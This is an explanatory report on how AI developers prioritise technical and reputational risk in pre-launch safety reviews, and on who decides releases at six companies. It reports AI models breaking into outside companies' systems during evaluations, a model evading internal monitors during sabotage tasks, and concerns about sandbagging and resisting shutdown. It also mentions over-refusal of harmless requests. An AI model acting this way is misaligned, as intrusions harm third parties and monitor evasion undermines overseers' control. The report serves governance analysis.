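# How AI developers weigh technical and reputational risk when choosing which safety reviews come first before a model launch

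## What are technical and reputational risk, and what does a safety review cover?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build large AI models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of data and can then write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Before releasing a new model or widening its use, a company runs a safety review, which consists of tests, deliberate attacks, safeguard checks and sign-offs. Staff never have time to test everything, so somebody has to decide which tests come first and which are launch gates, meaning conditions the company must meet before release.

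Technical risk is the harm a model could do to people, and reputational risk is the damage that a failure, a delay or an awkward disclosure could do to the company's standing. The two often overlap, since a model that breaks into a stranger's computers harms both the stranger and the company's reputation. When the two risks call for different tests first, the order depends on which risk the company prioritizes.

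### Who bears the loss

Technical risk is the chance and severity of harm from what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when someone manipulates it. This harm can fall on users and third parties, including people who have never used the model. Reputational risk is the chance that the company loses the trust of its users, customers, staff, investors or governments, and how much trust it would lose.

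Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction in its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It separates "harms to the world", which may be physical, psychological, financial or societal, from "harms to Anthropic", which may be reputational, legal, political or financial. The second category covers only harms that Anthropic suffers because it was Claude that acted, rather than another AI or a person.

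International standards contain a similar split. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, while ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under ISO 31000, a ruined launch is a risk even if nobody gets hurt. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for AI because they see protecting human life as the main aim.

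One failure can carry both technical and reputational risk. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before the announcement, which brought OpenAI bad press.

"Safety" is the usual word for both technical and reputational risk, so a claim that a model "passed its safety tests" doesn't show which kind of risk the tests covered. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes safety checks for harmful content, dangerous instructions and answers that violate usage policies, and an answer can violate a usage policy without hurting anyone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the tests on its model GPT-6 Astra, covers both the ability to break into well-protected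 systems and the tendency to refuse harmless requests, which mostly annoys customers.

### A launch, step by step

Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example. Much of the detail below comes from OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), which was published two days before the release, and outsiders have not necessarily confirmed it. In real launches, stages overlap, and a bad result sends the model back for more work.

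A safety review can begin while the model is still training, using an early checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. Developers may be tempted to skip repeating the tests on the final copy, but the results would then come from a slightly different model than the one people will use.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including dangerous things. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a fixed set of tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser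 and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's safety framework (its published policy on severe risks) requires stronger safeguards.

A team in a hurry can run the automated tests and skip the expert work. With Astra, that would have left a perfect score that might have come partly from memory. It would be worse to neglect isolating the test environment. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists 2026 break-ins involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that happened while the models were being evaluated, so the safety review itself was the source of the harm.

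The next step is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm. It is probably the easiest step to cut short without anyone noticing, because a developer can truthfully say "we red-teamed the model" after either one afternoon or two months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that the result depends on who the testers are, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has. According to Kumari, an Anthropic paper from November 2026 argued that tests with a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, where a user can shift the context over a long conversation.

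Some guidance treats part of this work as optional. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, separates minimum practices from recommended ones. For narrow models that anyone can download, it lists internal safety evaluation as a minimum practice but only recommends red-teaming the safety features before release.

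A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access or securing the files that contain the model. One common safeguard is a misuse classifier, a separate automated filter that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs. In safeguard tests, reviewers check whether these measures still work under attack. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards would have to catch the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. Anything that gets past all of them is part of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company has applied its safeguards.

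The shortcut here is to replay old attacks without looking for new ones. OpenAI did look for new ones as well, but in its 1 September post it judged the safeguards sufficient for release while describing a new wave of red-teaming as still under way. Two days later, it reported that it had run new rounds of automated attacks to validate its improvements. That order is defensible if the last round is only a confirmation, but it also means that a bad result would have had to overturn a conclusion OpenAI had already published.

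Internal deployment is use of the model by the company's own staff and systems, often before any public release. Ziosi and colleagues found that much less is known about how companies decide to deploy internally than about how they decide to launch publicly, and they cite researchers who suspect that rules for internal deployment may be largely absent. Customers don't see this stage, so a company can skip a review with little immediate harm to its reputation. Technical risk, however, begins before public release. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk. At this stage, OpenAI put Astra through an evaluation of its behaviour that could block internal use.

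The people responsible then meet to weigh the residual risk and decide whether to release the model, restrict it or wait. Under risk management standards, developers should reassess the risk after each new safeguard, and add more safeguards or halt if it is still too high. The meeting is already short, but a company can cut the evidence presented there by leaving tests unfinished, providing a summary in place of the results, or skipping a second assessment after a late fix. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. One proposed check is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's.

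A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. A company can leave details out of it, or publish it late, without changing the model. OpenAI published one for Astra, and its release-day summary included unwelcome findings. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers told it to.

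A company can release a model with restricted access, which means that only selected users get the model or that the company withholds some capabilities. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, which according to Fortune (2026) included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Skipping restricted access saves weeks and brings in customers sooner. The potential harm depends on the form of release, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the files for download.

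Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and says this takes significant computing power. That makes monitoring an obvious place to cut back, by checking only a sample or only some customers. Monitoring can also reduce goodwill, since OpenAI warned users that the system would sometimes stop legitimate work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds incident response and disclosure after this stage.

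### Where the two risks come apart

The table gives one example for each combination. The agent in the top left cell is a model that takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions.

| | High reputational risk | Low reputational risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High technical risk** | An agent breaks into an outside company's systems | The safeguards against biological misuse have a weakness that no one has noticed |
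| **Low technical risk** | The model gives an embarrassing but harmless answer, and a screenshot spreads | The model miscounts the objects in a holiday photograph |

Only the break-in example is supported by a named case. The biological example has to be hypothetical because nobody can name a weakness that nobody has noticed. It is still a reasonable concern. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little time or access.

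Examples can also move between cells without any change to the model. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. For about four months, the harm had happened but the public had no reason to think worse of Google. Similarly, the reputational risk of the biological weakness is low only as long as nobody finds it or nobody can trace the damage back to the model.

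### Why the conflict arises

Suppose five testers have ten working days left before a launch, or fifty person-days in total. A serious attempt to break the biological safeguards would take forty, and a sweep for embarrassing answers would take thirty, so they cannot do both properly. Developers do face this kind of choice, though the figures here are invented. If the model gives an embarrassing answer, users will probably find it in the first week and post it. A weakness in the biological safeguards may never be discovered, or only after someone has used it. A manager would start with the sweep if ranking the work by likely headlines, and with the safeguards if ranking it by harm.

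More time would make it easier to choose which reviews come first, but Bengio and colleagues point out that delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. They also describe a market failure in which many of the harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. An extra week of testing costs the company money now, even though much of the benefit goes to people outside it.

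Concern for reputation can still improve safety. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation involved, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of trials, and Astra attacked them in none. Pressure from a public failure led to a better test, at least for failures of that kind, but a weakness that stays hidden creates no such pressure.

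Delay also carries a reputational risk. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the pause as a loss of nerve and reported Anthropic's claim that its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. The pause had direct costs too. OpenAI wrote that tighter security in its research had brought "great cost and delays". Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that his company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A company may find its own caution harder to explain if it has presented a rival's caution as a weakness.

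A company that searches its records thoroughly can harm its reputation by disclosing what it finds. In July, after its staff went through 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. A developer that had never searched its records would have had nothing to announce. Staying silent also carries reputational risk, because staff know things that the public does not and can disclose them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who spoke in November about models that neither company had released.

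## Who decides whether a model is released?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about how they decide whether to release a model. At both companies, specialists prepare the evidence, a senior safety body or officer reviews it, and top executives decide. The boards can intervene, but the published rules rarely require them to vote before a release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have disclosed less.

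Who makes the final release decision affects how a company weighs technical and reputational risk. Testers mostly measure harm, while a chief executive also answers for revenue, investors and press coverage. When a safety review only advises the chief executive, reputation can enter the decision after the testers have finished their work.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the company's rules for release decisions. Before a launch, staff run automated capability tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report. If a model needs stronger safeguards, they also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could happen, the safeguards against each one, how well those safeguards work and the remaining risk. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from several parts of the company.

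The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stricter conditions. It can also request slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. It has a fast track for dangers that emerge suddenly, but the framework provides none for approaching launch dates.

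However, the group can't block a launch. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. He can do so without the group's participation, since it is explicitly barred from "filibustering" under the framework. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve renewable one-year terms, and decides how much money and staff the safeguards get.

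Overruling the group would still leave a record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but the framework does not require it to disclose that the group had advised against one.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024). The committee can demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. The committee is the strongest formal check on the chief executive,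 but it gets much of its information from the executives it oversees.

Lawyers also have a documented role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, provides for ongoing legal and compliance reviews. The general counsel and the chief compliance officer can propose changes to the document, and the legal department oversees them. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. Neither framework gives communications or product staff a role in launch decisions, but they may still take part, since OpenAI doesn't list the departments represented in the advisory group.

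OpenAI's rules may be changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). In its November account of risk management, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage, but wrote that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If "may" is meant literally, some decisions never reach the group.

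Accounts also differ on who prepares the evidence at OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that identified and measured potentially catastrophic capabilities. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides accept that these risks are now divided among senior staff.

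TNW argues that without a central team, no team has a complete view, and nobody is clearly responsible for the decision when a model becomes dangerous. It also argues that colleagues may file warnings with a central team and forget them, whereas specialists who work beside the engineers can get problems fixed. The reporting line probably matters more than the team's name. A specialist who reports to a product manager has to assess a launch that the manager wants, while one who reports to the head of safety has some protection from that pressure. If the reporting lines work as OpenAI described, its reply therefore weakens TNW's claim that people inside the teams shipping the product now make the decision.

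### Anthropic

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee who makes sure the company follows the policy. Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive and this officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body described below, but did not need either body's consent.

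Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the officer still oversees compliance, and that the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months giving its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. The board and the Trust must approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose a similar one.

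The approval rule covers the argument most likely to be distorted by competition, since a company in a hurry can usually point to a less careful rival. But it leaves management to decide on most launches. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have required board approval for any model above a certain capability level, which they consider a fairly easy way to increase accountability.

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to balance the public interest against the interests of its shareholders. The trustees hold Class T shares, which mainly let them elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained the power in April to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and the company must now brief it regularly. None of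 this lets the Trust veto a launch. The trustees could elect directors who would replace the chief executive, but that would probably take too long to stop an imminent release.

The founders have a great deal of power in this system. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic made Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The founders also kept voting control when Anthropic went public in November 2026. This protects them from outside investors who might want to punish a delay, and makes it easier for Amodei to hold back models, as he did at the end of that month. But outside investors who wanted more caution could not force it on them either.

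Voting control may also affect the Trust, because under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Whether the founders could now do this alone depends on the size of the majority required and which shares count towards it.

Employees can object by reporting suspected violations anonymously, and staff with regular clearance can read the Risk Reports without redactions. These checks could matter more as tests become less conclusive, because when a result is ambiguous, the decision depends more on the judgement of the people in charge and on what they want to be true. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its capability thresholds, which concerned AI doing AI research, required assessments that were more subjective than it would like.

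### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind separates its testers more clearly than the other companies do. According to the technical reports on its Gemini models, the team building a model runs tests during development, and a group outside that team runs "assurance evaluations" for the release decision. The second group keeps its test questions from the developers so that they can't tune the model to pass. The results go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, which chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired in 2025. The council informs release decisions, but Google has not disclosed whether the council can block a release.

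Google DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which focuses on risks from very capable future systems. The February 2025 version of the company's safety framework requires one or more governance bodies to approve the plan for dealing with a model that comes close to a dangerous capability. The framework lists these two councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples, but doesn't specify which council must approve the plan or what happens if they disagree.

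Microsoft's 2025 framework assigns the release decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. Staff give them test results from before and after the safeguards were added, along with a case that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. The framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Because the executives must weigh benefits openly, commercial arguments are a formal part of the decision, which makes them easier to examine than if they were made informally.

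Under Meta's 2025 framework, research and product teams review the residual risk, and reviewers from other disciplines join as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so the board would struggle to overrule him for long.

Including more departments does not guarantee a cautious decision. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta removed the passages allowing these conversations after Reuters asked about them.

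In its 2025 risk framework, xAI made "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. It did not name a committee that reviews launches or anyone who can block one.

The table summarises the published arrangements. The entries for the last four companies come from 2025 documents, and later revisions may have reassigned some of these powers.

| Company | Who prepares the evidence | Who may block a launch | Who decides | Who may overrule | Legal, policy, communications and product staff |
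|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Specialist safety teams | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The chief executive or a designated person | The board | Legal and compliance staff review the process; other roles undisclosed |
| **Anthropic** | Undisclosed which teams | The board and the Trust, if the case relies on marginal risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 rules | The board; the Trust only through the directors it elects | Undisclosed |
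| **Google DeepMind** | The model team and separate assurance testers | Undisclosed; councils approve plans for dangerous capabilities | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The chief operating officer has co-chaired a council; other roles undisclosed |
| **Microsoft** | Undisclosed which teams | Executives responsible for AI governance | The same executives or their delegates | Board oversight; exact powers undisclosed | Undisclosed |
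| **Meta** | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | The same leadership team | Undisclosed | Product teams review risk; legal and policy staff have approved chatbot rules |
| **xAI** | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The column on staff has the most gaps, though it would be the most useful for understanding reputational risk. A communications director who attends the launch meeting can argue for testing whatever would look worst in the press. None of the six companies has disclosed whether that happens.

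### The three lines of defence

Banks and other heavily regulated businesses often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who build or sell the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second sets rules for them and challenges their assessments. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, described how AI companies could adopt this structure.

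Suppose a product team reports that its misuse classifier blocks nearly all dangerous requests. The second line would ask how the team measured this and might demand a harder test. An auditor would check whether the second line asks such questions, whether it has ever stopped anything, and whether the board heard about it. The auditor's reporting line is essential, because an auditor who reported to the chief executive would have to criticise their own boss's decisions.

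In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that these companies especially need the third line, internal audit. Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or noticing them, and a company may struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use. The risks are also hard to assess, so a board that hears only from management may get too optimistic a picture. Auditors could find practices that don't work, give the board a second source of information, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that internal audit might not be enough.

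There are good reasons to doubt that internal audit would help. Many banks had three lines of defence on paper before the 2008 financial crisis. Auditors might also lack the expertise to judge a test of biological capabilities, and could end up only checking that the right forms exist. A clean audit could then make a company more confident without making its models safer. The case for internal audit is therefore stronger for simple procedural failures, such as a skipped approval or a test result that never reached the board, than for hard scientific questions.

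At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group acts as a second line, but its independence is limited because leadership appoints it. Some of its members may also run teams whose models they review. For the third line, OpenAI's two frameworks provide for outside audits of security controls, but neither mentions an internal audit function for release decisions. One may still exist, because the Frontier Governance Framework is the public summary of a longer document.

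An auditor also needs a written argument to check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before it continues its most advanced reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI was still writing the rules for this requirement.

Anthropic's second line is the Responsible Scaling Officer. When Kaplan took the job, he was a founder who had helped build the models and owned part of the company. Under the 2025 rules, the officer also helped make the decisions whose compliance he oversaw. The closest thing to a third line is the outside firm that checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The Trust's new say over who reviews the Risk Reports is also useful because it makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a lenient reviewer.

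Anthropic has also checked its own work, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second problem is more serious because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The company concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk. It was probably right about the delay, but an independent auditor's judgment of the weak tests would have been more credible than its own.

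Google DeepMind's assurance testers fit the second line well because they work outside the team whose model they test. Of the six, only Microsoft clearly mentions internal audit in its framework. Large listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta normally have internal auditors for their finances, but neither has disclosed whether those auditors examine model launches.

European rules push companies towards this model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assign responsibility for owning, monitoring and overseeing risks, and for providing assurance that the system works. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, included a section on defining these responsibilities in a sample framework based on the code. Embedded evaluators could do some of the independent checking. Four outside organisations began such work at OpenAI in November 2026, according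 to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Still, it is easier to judge a structure on paper than to find out whether people use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including some on governance, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These scores measure what companies have promised, so they would not have revealed the failure described next.

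### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft used to share a Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of their most powerful models. In late 2022, before GPT-4's release, Microsoft tested an early version of the model with Bing users in India without the board's approval.

The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

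OpenAI's own directors also didn't know about the breach. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway and mentioned it after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had raised it.

In its submission to the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, OpenAI described GPT-4 as the first deployment eligible for the joint board's review, so the approval requirement failed with the first model it covered.

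Microsoft's product team could run the test because it already had the model and the servers. The launch gate was a rule that the team should ask first, but nothing in the system enforced it. The team may not have considered a small trial in one country a release, although members of the public used it. OpenAI's current framework sends unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group, but this helps only if someone tells the group about them.

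A stronger gate would make the launch technically impossible without approval. A company could set its servers to block outside users from a new model until a second person, from outside the product team, unlocks it. OpenAI lists a similar control, approval by several people, among its protections against theft of the files that contain an unreleased model. None of the six companies has disclosed whether it protects launches in the same way.

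An internal auditor could also have caught the problem by comparing the list of models in use with the list of approvals. This requires no AI expertise, and the auditor could have told OpenAI's directors about the test before they heard of it in a hallway.

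## Which reviews do the companies' own rules put first?

A safety framework settles part of the testing order before anyone schedules a launch. The company names a few severe risks, sets capability thresholds for them, and requires certain tests and safeguards before launch. Staff may test for many other problems, but the framework does not make the release depend on those results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all prioritize biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks.

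### How OpenAI chooses its risks

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has an unusually explicit selection rule. OpenAI measures a capability before every launch that the framework covers if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
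- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using tools such as those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

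OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for the list. Three areas qualify as what OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The severity criterion excludes the most. A chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself falls far below it, as does a scam that empties a pensioner's bank account. Many such cases could add up to great suffering, but under the last criterion, sudden or irreversible disasters take priority over harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI has other policies and safeguards for smaller harms, so it may still test for them even though the framework leaves them out.

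The measurability criterion is more awkward, because a danger that nobody knows how to test could be as serious as one that a benchmark can measure. OpenAI puts such dangers on a second list, called Research Categories, and works on better tests and threat models for them. The list includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Nuclear weapons are also on it, partly because OpenAI can't fully study them without classified information.

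Persuasion is on neither list. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked it. In 2025 OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need a response from society as a whole and don't meet the definition of severe harm. It chose to handle them through its rules on model behaviour and its bans on political campaigning.

Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the Critical threshold for persuasion in the framework's first version described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. It argues that society couldn't cope with such a model even with advance warning, and that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI's argument works better for ordinary propaganda, which platforms and election laws can help limit, than for the extreme ability OpenAI once thought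 worth tracking.

Manipulation has since reappeared in some companies' rules. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for both harmful manipulation and loss of control. A separate OpenAI document, which the company calls the foundation of its approach, does not cover manipulation.

### High and Critical

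OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical** | Gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
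| **Cybersecurity** | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| **AI self-improvement** | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months |

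OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity. If a model is rated Critical in any area, OpenAI needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, so it wrote that it would halt further development until it had.

The consequences of a High finding also depend on the area. In self-improvement, it triggers only security controls, mainly against theft of the model. In cybersecurity, it also triggers safeguards against the model acting against its instructions during large-scale internal deployment. A model that was very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking could therefore be exempt from those safeguards.

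### From early test to decision

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that might help people make biological weapons. Staff first check whether the framework covers the launch. It covers every frontier model intended for outside users, important agents used only inside the company, and significant changes to an old model, such as publishing its weights. Small updates and reduced versions of an existing model usually aren't covered unless their abilities jump unexpectedly. This is the easiest place for a hurried team to save time, since the review of an "incremental update" may never start.

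OpenAI runs the automated tests next. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The biological tests cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

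If the scores stay low, the Safety Advisory Group can end the inquiry. If they are high or hard to interpret, the group can request slower expert work, which OpenAI calls a "deep dive". The quick test therefore largely determines whether the slower one happens. This saves time sensibly as long as the quick test errs towards false alarms. If it misses a danger, the experts who could have found it may never examine the model. To deal with sandbagging, OpenAI either finds a test method that overcomes it or assumes a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

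If the group finds that the model is High, staff decide how well each safeguard must work and compile the Safeguards Report. In the report, they might argue that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To check the monitoring claim, testers might count how many fake accounts they can create before anyone notices. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with the safeguards on, but abandoned that approach as flawed.

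Many safeguards carry over from earlier releases, and OpenAI expects most launches to need little new stress-testing. It can also begin work on safeguards before the formal finding. The group then makes its recommendation to the chief executive. Under OpenAI's rules, it should keep any further demands as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. The group may therefore consider the launch schedule when choosing extra reviews, but it must still find that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

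In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the framework gives no figure for how low the risk must be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a serious weakness when time is short, because a team can accept more risk as the deadline approaches and still claim to have followed the rules.

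### Acting before the proof

Capability tests rarely show exactly which day a model crossed a threshold, so Google DeepMind sets alerts below its thresholds. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Test results trigger an alert when they suggest that a model could reach one of these levels before the next round of tests.

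In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google's early warning for a cyberattack capability level. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level, so it kept the model available, planned more frequent tests and sped up work on safeguards. Such an alert gives staff time to prepare before the difficult decision, but it only helps if they use that time and the next model doesn't improve faster than they expected.

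Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Its policy at the time required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It couldn't do so for Opus 4, so it applied ASL-3 without having established that the model could provide such help.

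One test shows why the result was unclear. Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The groups were small, each average had a margin of about 13 percentage points, and someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to its level of concern to dismiss.

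The precaution added misuse classifiers aimed at biological and chemical weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic could be cautious partly because it had already built the safeguards. A company that hadn't would have faced a delay, and its staff would have had a stronger motive to read an ambiguous result as reassuring.

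OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the company could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and had classified Astra as its first Critical model.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

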